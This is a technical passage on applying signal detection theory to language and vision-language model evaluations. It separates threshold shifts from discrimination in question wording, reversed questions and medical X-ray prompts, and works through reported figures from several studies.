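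A hypothetical model has a criterion of +3.0 on the "wise" question and −2.0 on the "mistake" question. Half the sum (τ_d) is +0.5 and half the difference (b) is +2.5, so the model has a nearly neutral threshold and a strong preference for "no". A developer who saw only the +3.0 might train the model to act on less evidence. Lowering τ_d by 3 would bring the "wise" criterion to 0 but push the "mistake" criterion to −5. If the criteria were instead +3.0 and +2.0, τ_d would be +2.5 and b only +0.5, and that training would make sense.

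Four of the 16 real models had a b between +3 and +4 and a τ_d within one unit of zero. The evidence scores run only from −3 to +3, so their bias toward "no" was at least as large as the strongest evidence in the test. These models answered "no" to most questions, whichever way round the question was asked. Some of the other models had a slight bias toward "yes".

| Model | τ on the "wise" question | Evidence threshold, τ_d | Pull toward "no", b |
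|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +3.57 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| gemma-3-27b | +2.45 | +3.42 | −0.97 |

The other twelve models were still reluctant after b was removed. The evidence is strongest for the seven that had a positive criterion under all three reversed wordings. For three of the remaining five, some or all of the reversed fits were degenerate, so their values of τ_d mean little.

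The model JEV returns a probability that a statement is true and produces no text, so it can't be biased toward an answer word. Its calculated b was −0.20 ± 0.24, which is consistent with zero. JEV still leaned against using the tools, with a τ of +1.35, so a model can lean against tool use without a bias against the word "yes".

### What the separation assumes

Two measurements are enough to solve for the two unknowns only if the evidence threshold is the same under both wordings. The threshold might differ, because the word "mistake" could make a model more careful about using the tool by suggesting that something might go wrong.

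Suppose the reversed question makes the invented model require 2 extra units of evidence before using the tool. The measured criteria are still +3.0 and −2.0, but now −2.0 equals τ_d + 2 − b. This gives τ_d = −0.5 and b = +3.5, whereas the simple algebra gave +0.5 and +2.5. In general, the simple algebra overestimates τ_d by half the extra evidence required and underestimates b by the same amount.

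Results from two models are some reason to doubt the assumption. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B had positive criteria when asked whether using the tool was unwise or a mistake, but negative criteria when asked whether the person should avoid it. "Yes" meant the same thing in all three questions, so something about the word "avoid" must have affected the criterion.

Another kind of caution would affect only b. Mill and O'Connor's participants were careful about whichever answer the question named. A model with the same tendency would be less likely to call the tool wise and also less likely to call it a mistake, just as if it preferred the word "no". Huang's letter labels and swapped option orders could separate out the effects of the word and its position, but Dong and colleagues did not combine them with the reversed questions.

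### Did discrimination survive the reversal?

The algebra also assumes that the slope stays the same, but Dong and colleagues do not report slopes for the reversed wordings, which they call "the noisier conditions". They report that models kept much the same ranking by slope under the five rephrasings that did not reverse the question, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.94. This does not show that the slopes themselves stayed the same, because halving every model's slope would leave the ranking unchanged.

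For the four models with a strong preference for "no", the published figures show that the curve still rises with the evidence on the reversed questions. On those questions, the models chose to use the tool most of the time and had negative crossing points, which is possible only if the curve rises. A model that read "mistake" as if it said "wise" would have a falling curve, so these four models were not simply ignoring the reversal.

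The slopes of the curves are much less certain. The four models chose to use the tool on roughly 75% to 90% of the reversed questions. Together with the crossing points, these rates imply slopes somewhere between 0.25 and 0.8, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 on the original wording, so the models' discrimination may have held steady or fallen by half.

A flatter curve would distort the separation of τ_d and b, because the same pull toward "no" moves the crossing point further when the curve is flatter. Suppose a model has a neutral evidence threshold and a pull toward "no" of 1.5 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other). With a slope of 0.6 on the original question, its τ is 1.5/0.6, or +2.5. If the slope falls to 0.3 on the reversed question, the criterion there is −5.0. τ_d is then −1.25, so the model appears to favor using the tool even though its threshold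 is neutral. This could explain why three of the four models have a slightly negative τ_d.

### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion directly by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. On When2Call, steering made 11 of the 16 models they tried significantly more inclined to call a tool. Mistral-Small called one on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. The stability of d' is less informative here, because they considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

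They then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, a form of distillation. On questions not used in training, τ fell in all four models (from +2.33 to −2.11 for Qwen3-8B), while the slope did not change significantly in any of them. On five other benchmarks, AUC changed by no more than about 0.01.

Even so, most of the shift on FlipAct was a preference for "yes". After distillation, Qwen3-8B chose to use the tool 30 percentage points more often under the original wording but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings. A model that had become more willing to act would have chosen the tool more often under both. Some of the shift was not specific to the word "yes", since the distilled models also became more willing to call tools on two benchmarks that have no "yes" answer.

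Reasoning before answering significantly raised the slope in four small models, with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. In several larger models it moved the criterion instead. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's τ fell from +2.67 to +1.57 with reasoning on, while its slope stayed about the same.

### Telling a model how common the target is

Telling the model how often the target occurs is a more direct way to test whether its threshold can move while its discrimination stays the same. The cues in memory experiments give people this kind of information.

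In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and the versions of them post-trained as assistants. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. Some prompts included a sentence stating that about 20% of the texts in the study were AI-written, and in others the figure was 80%.

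For each text, Laubrock measured the log-odds of the model answering "AI" rather than "human". Ranking the texts by these log-odds gives an AUC, which can be converted to d'. A positive criterion c means the model is biased toward answering "human".

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so c could hardly move. The average change in c over all 72 was 1.19. The average change in d' was only 0.14, with no consistent direction.

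Discrimination was therefore roughly but not exactly unchanged. The interval for the change in d' excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about four. In the 14 comparisons in which the model was never stuck on one answer, c moved reliably in all 14 and d' in three. Swapping the order of the two answers had a similar effect, changing c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16 on average. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' between two wordings therefore means little, since a sentence that adds nothing about the individual texts can produce one that large.

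The shift was often the wrong size. For an ideal observer, going from a 20% share to an 80% share adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of every text. The base models shifted in the right direction, but by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65. If that shift were centred on even odds for a text, the probability of answering "AI" would rise from about 0.5% to 99.5%, compared with 20% to 80% for an ideal observer.

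Part of the overreaction arises because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general. Gemma's shift was also about half as large (5.61) when the sentence named the human share first. In the post-trained models, the shift varied considerably from text to text, so it was not a pure change of threshold, which would move every text by the same amount.

### When the whole problem is the threshold

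A model can give the same answer to every question even when it has most of the information it needs to answer correctly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others contained a single change that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

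The model's preference for "yes" over "no" was still stronger for the valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by that preference gave an AUC of 0.89. The answers didn't reflect these differences because all the preferences were on the "yes" side of the threshold. When the researchers moved the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. By the formulas in the first section, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to a d' of about 1.7, for which the best possible accuracy is about 80%. The new threshold therefore achieved practically all the accuracy that the ranking allowed.

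Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. Accuracy rose to 82%, mainly because the preferences were now centred on the threshold.

Villuri and colleagues tested whether the model's internal activations held even more information by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from them. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures it had not seen in training. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe was hardly better than the model's own preferences (0.99 against 0.98). Most of the apparent gap between what these models represented and what they answered was due to the threshold.

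### Answers that rank the cases backwards

A misplaced threshold can't explain all of Laubrock's results. The post-trained Qwen3 8B judged the newspaper segments with a d' of −1.01, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. Given a random human segment and a random AI segment, the model would favor "AI" more strongly for the human one about three times out of four.

Moving the threshold cannot correct a model that ranks two texts in the wrong order. Suppose a model's preference for "AI" is 2 for a human text and 1 for an AI text. A bias toward either answer shifts both scores by the same amount, so the human text still has the higher score. With a threshold above 2, the model labels both texts human. With a threshold below 1, it labels both AI, and with one between 1 and 2, it gets both wrong.

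Many of these models also had a badly placed threshold. In 23 of 36 conditions, they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Moving the threshold of a model with a negative d' would make its answers more varied, but they would be less accurate than guessing.

The models may have understood the question and still ranked the chat messages backwards. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences in the chats as signs of AI writing, but in this collection long words and adjectives were more common in the students' messages. Which cues are valid also depends on the kind of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chats, the probe also ranked them backwards.

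A training experiment supports this explanation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. On new articles, the model's d' was 4.28, compared with −0.30 after the same training without the judgments. On the chats, its d' was −0.58, because the model applied cues it had learned from the news articles to messages where those cues indicated the wrong answer.

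### Negated statements

Laubrock's tests of true and false statements come closer to the problem of reversed questions. They use simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Both examples are true, and a model needs the same kind of knowledge to judge them. The tests had 748 pairs of each type, with one true and one false statement in every pair.

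Laubrock tested two of the model families, OLMo 2 and Apertus, on the simple statements. Both judged them almost perfectly, with a d' of at least 4.38. On the negated statements, d' was only 0.80 for the OLMo 2 base model and −0.88 for the Apertus base model, and both answered "false" almost every time. Yet a probe perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones in both models.

The base models seem to have relied instead on whether the city and the country belong together. A probe trained on the simple statements measures this, and it ranked the negated statements backwards in both base models. Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers matched the probe's output on individual statements, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

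Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, fixed most of the problem. OLMo 2's d' rose to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly.

A probe can detect information that the model may not use, so Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. Copying only the states for the words after the statement, halfway through the network, completely repaired the base models' answers. In OLMo 2, though, copying the states for the statement itself at a slightly earlier layer transferred 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had changed both how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement and how it turned that representation into an answer.

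Comparing the model's own ranking with a probe's helps to locate the fault:

| Task and model | AUC of the model's preference | AUC of the probe | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.89 | 0.96 | Threshold |
| Negated statements, OLMo 2 base | 0.71 | 1.00 | Threshold, and little use of the information |
| Negated statements, Apertus base | 0.27 | 1.00 | Threshold, and a reversed ranking |
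| Long routes on a grid | 0.54 | 0.58 | Almost no information to use |

The last row comes from a test in which Villuri and colleagues asked where an ant would end up after a series of moves. When the route was too long for the model to follow, neither its preferences nor the probe separated right answers from wrong ones well, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

### When is it only the threshold?

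A framing effect is a threshold effect only if the model ranks the cases equally well under both wordings. "Threshold effect" is a reasonable description of what happened when Laubrock stated a base rate or swapped the order of the answers, because neither change gave the model anything new to work out about an individual text.

Reversing a question changes a model's discrimination, because the model has to combine the reversal with what it knows about the case. Qwen3-0.6B, whose only serious problem on the plain question was its threshold, failed to do this. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, its accuracy fell to 38%. It answered "no" 40 times, and 32 of those answers were about invalid conclusions, for which "yes" was now correct. These figures imply a test of about 200 items and, after recoding, a d' of about −0.9. When the model answered "no", it seems to have been answering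 the original question.

The threshold explanation is more plausible for larger post-trained models, which mostly handle negation well. The final versions of all six of Laubrock's models had a d' of at least 3.10 on the negated statements. OLMo 2 had the lowest score, and it did worse than on the simple statements, which it had judged almost perfectly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is good at a task in its plain form will discriminate as well when the statements are negated.

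Four models in FlipAct probably have a strong preference for "no", since their answers still followed the evidence in the right direction when the question was reversed. But without the slopes for the reversed question, we can't say the preference was the only thing that differed between the two wordings. A slope near or below zero would make the separation into τ_d and b meaningless, because the crossing point would no longer mark the amount of evidence the model requires.

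## What happens when medical image models are asked about presence or absence?

A prompt can largely determine how often an image model reports a disease, even when the model can't tell sick patients from healthy ones. Li and Chong (2024), in *Prompt-Induced Bias in Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 200 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, half of whom had pneumonia. Its hit rate was 0.18 with a neutral prompt and rose as the prompts became more suggestive, reaching 0.99 with a leading prompt. The AUC stayed between 0.35 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

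At an AUC of 0.5, a model that detects 18% of pneumonia cases also reports pneumonia in about 18% of healthy children, and one that detects 99% reports it in about 99% of them. Accuracy is 50% both times, while the criterion c falls from about +0.92 to −2.33. The leading prompt therefore greatly shifted the threshold of a model that could not usefully distinguish children with pneumonia from healthy ones. Anyone who looked only at the hit rate would have thought the prompt had made a useless detector nearly perfect.

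Discrimination was never good, but it may have differed between some of the prompts. The lowest AUC was 0.35, and guessing on 200 films would rarely give a value so far below 0.5, so the model probably ranked healthy children above sick ones under at least one prompt. If Li and Chong calculated the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts, that prompt can't have been the leading one, because a hit rate of 0.99 would put the AUC at 0.495 or above.

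A prompt that describes one finding can also make a model less likely to report a different one. In *When Prompts Mislead* (2026), a model examined photographs of the retina for drusen (yellow deposits) and for hemorrhages. Its hit rate for drusen was 0.82 at baseline, 0.90 when the prompt described drusen and 0.72 when it described hemorrhages. Like Loftus's leading questions, these prompts gave the model information about the picture, which it might reasonably have treated as true.

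### From no findings to every finding

The required form of the answer can matter as much as a hint. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, tested three models on six findings, using X-rays from two American collections and a Spanish one. In one procedure, LLaVA-Med, a medical version of the open model LLaVA, had to state whether each finding was present or absent, and a program extracted the answers from its text. In the other, the researchers asked about one finding at a time and took a one-word answer. LLaVA-Med never reported a finding as present in 60,070 judgments under the first procedure, but always did under the second.

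This too looks like a shift in threshold without any ability to discriminate. On the Spanish films, LLaVA-Med's preference for "yes" over "no" had an AUC of 0.468, which is near chance. The films contained usable evidence, since CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, reached 0.692 on the same images and labels.

Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the model, the prompt or their program caused the switch. The program counted all six findings as absent when a text called the film normal overall, so a habit of writing that the chest looked normal could have produced the absent results. The "yes" answers are easier to attribute to the model. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that LLaVA-Med said "yes" to all 2,513 questions it answered, whichever patient's film they showed it.

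CheXagent had the opposite problem on the Spanish films. Its usual output missed every case of five of the six findings, even though its yes-no preferences ranked the films better than chance, with an AUC of 0.692 (a d' of about 0.7). No finding occurred in more than 9.3% of the films. By the formula for rare targets given earlier, the threshold c that maximises accuracy at this d' is therefore about +3.2 or higher, which would produce almost no positive reports. CheXagent's usual output was thus close to the best policy for accuracy alone, even though it was useless for finding disease.

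MedGemma and CheXagent gave the same verdict under both procedures on 89.7% and 85.1% of judgments, respectively. Most verdicts were "absent", so the two procedures would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.200 for MedGemma and 0.518 for CheXagent. One-word answers were also less accurate, by 3.0 percentage points for MedGemma and 11.4 for CheXagent. Because the findings were so rare, the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the threshold or discrimination changed.

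### "Is this image normal?" or "Is this image abnormal?"

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an absence question, "Is this image normal?", with a presence question, "Is this image abnormal?" Both questions asked for a one-word answer. The study tested LLaVA, LLaVA-Med, Gemma and MedGemma, all with 4 to 7 billion parameters, on 50 films with pneumonia and 50 with no recorded finding.

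The reported results include the number of correct answers and an F1 score, but not hits and false alarms. Those can be calculated, because F1 is 2TP/(2TP + errors), where TP is the number of correct answers in the category that counts as positive. LLaVA answered the "abnormal" question correctly 50 times with an F1 of 0.07, which means it called 2 of the pneumonia films and 2 of the clear films abnormal.

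On the "normal" question, LLaVA classified 55 of the 100 films correctly, with an F1 of 0.53. It must therefore have called either 45 or 55 films abnormal, depending on whether F1 counted "abnormal" or "normal" as positive. In either case its d' was about 0.25, compared with 0 on the presence question. Reversing the question raised the rate at which LLaVA reported an abnormality at least elevenfold, but the model could still barely distinguish abnormal films from normal ones.

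Dong and colleagues' method for separating a threshold from a preference for "no" also works with c. LLaVA's c was +1.75 on the presence question and within 0.13 of zero on the absence question. Half the sum and half the difference of these values are both between 0.8 and 0.95, so LLaVA was biased against calling a film abnormal and biased by a similar amount toward the word "no". As in FlipAct, this assumes that the underlying threshold was the same for both questions.

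MedGemma's results changed much less between the two questions. Its d' was 0.95 on the presence question and about 1.05 on the absence question, and its c was 0.05 to 0.28 lower on the absence question. With 100 films, differences this small could be due to chance. Gemma's scores don't show whether it called nearly every film abnormal or nearly every film normal on the absence question.

The order of the options had a larger effect on MedGemma. It classified 56 films correctly when the choice was "A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia" and 75 when the options were reversed. The F1 scores imply that it found 6 of the 50 pneumonias in the first order and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either. A less strict threshold could explain the increase, but d' can't be estimated reliably without any false alarms.

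LLaVA's response to the same reversal is clearer. It never chose pneumonia when that option came first, but chose it for 39 of the pneumonia films and 29 of the clear ones when it came last. Hits and false alarms both rose, as they would if its decision threshold had shifted. LLaVA-Med chose "No pneumonia" for every film in both orders.

Naming the disease seems to have changed more than MedGemma's threshold. When the model was asked about pneumonia and given a list of its signs, the scores imply 27 hits and 1 false alarm. When it was asked whether the image was abnormal, they imply 31 hits and 13 false alarms. If only the threshold had changed, the model would have found about 47 pneumonias at the second false-alarm rate, assuming the evidence varies equally among images with and without pneumonia. "Abnormal" is also a vaguer target, and some of the false alarms may be real abnormalities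 that the labels leave out. Still, the effect is the opposite of the one in radiologists, who made more false marks when told to report only nodules.

### A wording that seemed to improve both rates

Two presence questions can also give very different results. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) studied whether the larger MedGemma-27B uses an X-ray when it can also read the radiologist's report. They replaced each X-ray with another, usually from the same patient, and checked whether the answer changed. It changed on 4.26% of trials with the report and 20.94% without it. Warning the model that the report might be wrong had no measurable effect on how often its answers followed the image, whereas Kunar and Watson's strong warning about CAD did make people search elsewhere.

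In a side experiment, the researchers changed "Does this chest X-ray show ...?" to "Is ... present on this chest X-ray?" Without the report, balanced accuracy rose from 0.479 to 0.621 and specificity from 0.06 to 0.29. These figures imply that the hit rate also rose, from about 0.90 to about 0.95.

| Question, with no report shown | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this chest X-ray show ...?" | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.29 | −1.41 |
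| "Is ... present on this chest X-ray?" | 0.95 | 0.71 | +1.11 | −1.11 |

Hits rose and false alarms fell, which a shift in threshold alone cannot produce. Taken at face value, the word "present" moved the model from slightly worse than guessing to moderate discrimination.

But the two rates come from different questions. For the 2,707 films with a finding, the researchers asked about that finding. For the 492 films with no finding, they asked whether there was "any acute cardiopulmonary finding". The new wording could have made MedGemma slightly more likely to answer "yes" about specific findings and much less likely to answer "yes" to the general question, with no change in how well it distinguished positive from negative films on either question. The experiment can't distinguish this from better discrimination.

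Another reason for caution is that the figures for the two wordings may not describe what the model would have written. The researchers took the model's answer to be whichever lowercase word, "yes" or "no", had the higher probability of being its first word. Each had an average probability of less than 1 in 10,000, because the model nearly always started with a capital letter. When the researchers counted all the common spellings, the share of answers that changed with the film in this same design, without the report, rose from 10.28% to 17.35%.

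When the prompt included the report, the wording of the question made no difference, and balanced accuracy was about 0.908 both times. The model could read the answer in the report, so it had little need to judge the film.

### Erasing the lesion and asking again

To measure false alarms fairly, researchers need images with and without the finding that are otherwise similar. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) made such pairs from 219 images of lesions, including polyps, tumours and abnormalities on chest X-rays. Software painted over the lesion with plausible tissue in one copy, and in a control copy it painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. The researchers asked the same question about both copies, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

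Their score, the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG), is the share of erased images on which the model denies the finding, minus the share of control images on which it does. Suppose that a model always either reports or denies. The share of denials is then 1 minus the share of reports, so

ESG = (1 − FA) − (1 − H) = H − FA

H is the share of control images on which the model reports the finding, and FA is the share of erased images on which it does. The difference, H − FA, is also known as the Youden index. A model that always answers "yes" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "no" scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that responds only to the editing treats both copies alike, so it also scores 0.

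The nine commercial models, some released in autumn 2026, reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images and had ESGs from 0.269 to 0.470. Adding a model's two published figures gives its H, provided the model outputs a request for a better image equally often after both kinds of edit.

| Model | H | FA | ESG | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.470 | 1.41 | −0.48 |
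| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.329 | 1.02 | −0.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.306 | 1.03 | −0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.269 | 0.91 | −0.75 |
| MedScope-4B (trained on such pairs) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.758 | 2.36 | +0.13 |

ESG mostly measures discrimination, but it also depends on the decision threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have practically the same discrimination (d'), and Opus scores higher because its threshold is closer to the midpoint. If both thresholds were at the midpoint (c = 0), both models would score about 0.39.

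When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a finding and all returned requests for a better image, so the question by itself did not cause the false alarms. Something in the images from which the lesion had been erased still suggested a lesion, and sometimes the lesion itself was still visible. Specialists who examined 36 of these images, without knowing which images had been edited, still saw the finding on 16. On the other 20, the nine models reported it 43.3% of the time on average, so imperfect erasure explains only part of the result.

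General questions led to more of these reports than specific ones. The models reported 26.9% of the erased polyps when asked about a polyp and 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. The two kinds of question covered different images, and an erased image might contain some other abnormality, so wording may not explain the whole difference. The result is consistent with MedGemma's extra false alarms when the question used the word "abnormal".

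MedScope-4B is a small open model that the researchers trained on edited images of this kind. On such images, it found about as many lesions as the commercial models with far fewer false alarms, which is a gain in discrimination. That gain did not carry over to 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy video frames, each pair from one patient, where it scored 0.243, the same as its base model. On new edited images from other datasets, it reported a lesion in only 8.3% of the images where one had been erased, but it was also correct on only 47.6% of the images that had one, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some of its advantage on these images therefore came from a stricter threshold for reporting a lesion.

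Lotfinia and colleagues obtained the same measure by swapping whole films between patients instead of editing them. Their score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate on the replacement films, counting only questions that the model had first answered correctly. It was 0 for LLaVA-Med and between 0.227 and 0.418 for the four systems that clearly used the image. Swapping avoids editing artefacts, but the two films then differ in many ways besides the finding.

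### How often does a paraphrase change the answer?

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 92,856 rewordings of 26,850 chest X-ray questions and measured how often rewording changed a model's answer, which they call a flip. A language model checked that each rewording had the same correct answer as the original. The main test therefore excludes true reversals, such as "Is there X?" and "Is X absent?", and compares presence questions with other presence questions.

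Saillab's August 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark includes several recent general-purpose models. On the 500 hardest questions from each of three collections, Kimi K3 flipped on 5.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9.7%. Claude Opus 5 flipped on 8.4% with thinking off and 9.5% with adaptive thinking, so extra reasoning did not obviously help. Medical models were tested on the full benchmark, where rates ranged from 9.5% for MedGemma-27B to 33.7% for RadFM, an older model. The two sets of figures aren't comparable because the questions differ in difficulty.

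A low flip rate can be a bad sign. MedGemma-1.5-4B flipped on only 0.8% of the Vietnamese pairs because it answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. In a separate test by Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma-27B flipped less often than its 4B version. But when they replaced the film with a blank image, the 27B model gave the same answer on 85.0% of questions, compared with 66.4% for the 4B model.

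Some of the flips look like threshold shifts. MedGemma-4B was more likely to answer "yes" when the question was casual ("Can you see X?", "Does this show X?") than when it was formal ("Is there evidence of X?", "Is X present?"). Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of this to one feature of the model's internal activity, which was strong for formal questions and weak for casual ones. Across 158 flips, undoing the change in that feature reversed an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 cases.

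The same two wordings appear in *Modalens*. Changing "Does this chest X-ray show" to "Is ... present" should make MedGemma more conservative, which fits the drop in its false alarm rate from 0.94 to 0.71. But a more conservative threshold should also have lowered the hit rate, which rose instead.

Switching the feature off for every question cut the share of questions with a flip from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure how false positives and false negatives changed, so their flip rates can't be used to separate threshold shifts from losses of discrimination.

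### Choosing "No consolidation"

The contradictions in CXR-ContraBench are different. When asked which finding is present, a model picks "No consolidation," which does not name a finding. MedGemma-4B did this on 153 of the 235 items described in the first section.

Fang and colleagues repeated the test on 135,754 questions built from a larger set of images, and MedGemma-4B chose the negated option on 62.6% of them. On another 25,900 questions, which asked which finding was absent, the published accuracies imply that it chose the negated option 36.7% of the time. A model that merely required strong evidence would choose "No consolidation" more often when there was no consolidation. MedGemma did the opposite, but this doesn't prove that it used the evidence backwards, because the question changed along with the images.

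Fang and colleagues removed the negated option from 210 of the items to see whether it had caused the errors. The remaining options in each item were the finding that was present and two that were absent, all worded without negation.

| Model | With a negated option | Positive options only |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00% | 56.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.00% | 46.19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95% | 60.95% |
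| GPT-4o | 62.38% | 45.71% |

The negated option clearly misled the first three models. But MedGemma-4B still got 43% of the items wrong without it, so it was also poor at identifying the finding on the film. GPT-4o did worse without the negated option, perhaps because the original format contains a clue. If the options are "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis", the finding named twice is always the right one.

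This clue explains why a simple rule that doesn't use the image can raise MedGemma-4B from 31.49% to 96.60% when changing the threshold could not. The rule applies only if the question clearly asks about presence or absence, exactly one option is negated, the model has chosen that option, and there is one positive counterpart to switch to. On a presence question, it then replaces "No consolidation" with "Consolidation".

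Forbidding the negated option would be the most extreme threshold change, and the control with only positive options comes close to that. In this control, MedGemma-4B had to choose a finding from the film, and it scored 56.67%. The control was somewhat harder than deleting the negated option would have been, because it added another absent finding, but the 40-point gap shows how much of the repair comes from the format. On a film that showed only atelectasis, the rule would change a true "No consolidation" into a false "Consolidation".

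Asking the models to reason step by step reduced errors on presence questions but didn't eliminate them. MedGemma-4B chose the negated form of a present finding 122 times, down from 153, and Qwen2.5-VL's count fell from 153 to 57. On 507 questions about which finding was absent, reasoning raised LLaVA-Med's count of negated choices from 42 to 446. Fang and colleagues score "No pneumothorax" as a contradiction on these questions because they want the bare name "Pneumothorax". That seems harsh, since "No pneumothorax" is a true description of a film without one.

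Models can have difficulty with negation without favoring "No". In *NAST* (2026), seven medical models that score how well a caption matches an image all did worse on negated options than on affirmative ones. MedGemma's tendency to choose the negated option may therefore be specific to models that generate answers, or to this way of listing the choices.

### Threshold, discrimination or inversion?

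| Comparison | Model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or leading prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Threshold, with no useful discrimination |
| Extracted verdicts or one-word answers | LLaVA-Med | Threshold in effect, but the prompt or the program may be responsible |
| "Abnormal?" or "normal?" | LLaVA | Threshold, including a pull toward "no" |
| "Abnormal?" or "normal?" | MedGemma-4B | Nothing measurable with 100 films |
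| "Abnormal?" or "pneumonia?" | MedGemma-4B | Discrimination, for a different target |
| "Show" or "present" | MedGemma-27B | Unsettled |
| Paraphrases | Recent general and medical models | Unsettled |
| Lesion intact or erased | Nine commercial models | No wording changed; the test measures mainly discrimination |
| Negated option offered | MedGemma-4B | Inversion or attraction to "No", unsettled, on top of poor discrimination |

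Researchers could settle the two open wording comparisons with films they already have. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues asked all 14 of their questions about every film in their main experiment, so repeating it with "present" would give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the same question. Sadanandan and Behzadan know the correct answer to each question, so they could count flips separately for films with and without the finding. CXR-ContraBench needs new items in which the finding named twice is sometimes absent and the other finding is the right answer. A model that detects consolidation but gives the opposite answer would then choose "No consolidation" mostly when consolidation was present, while a model that chooses that option because it contains the word would do so about equally often whether consolidation was present or absent.

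## When does signal detection analysis give the wrong answer?

The formula for d' assumes that evidence varies as much among the nodule films as among the clear ones. If it doesn't, d' can change when only the threshold has moved, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that a question made a model worse at telling the films apart.

The assumption often fails because nodules range from obvious to barely visible, while clear films all lack nodules. The evidence from nodule films therefore tends to be more spread out, which makes their bell curve wider.

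### Two values of d' on one ROC curve

Suppose the clear films have an average evidence of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the nodule films have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. With the threshold at t, z(FA) is −t, as before. For the nodule films, the distance from the threshold has to be divided by their own standard deviation, so z(H) = (2 − t)/1.67. Putting the two together gives

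z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6 z(FA)

This is the observer's ROC curve with both axes in z units, where it becomes a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the clear films divided by that of the nodule films. If s were 1, d' would be the same at every point on the line. Here s is 0.6, and d' depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | FA | H | c | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.58 | +0.72 | 1.86 | 1.46 |
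| Lenient | 0.30 | 0.81 | −0.18 | 1.41 | 1.46 |

If the two rows came from two wordings, an evaluator using d' would correctly report that the second wording had lowered the threshold, but would wrongly report that it had also reduced the observer's discrimination by a quarter.

The error can also hide a real change. If the second wording had raised the hit rate to 0.91 at the same false-alarm rate of 0.30, discrimination would have improved, but d' would have been 1.86 for both wordings.

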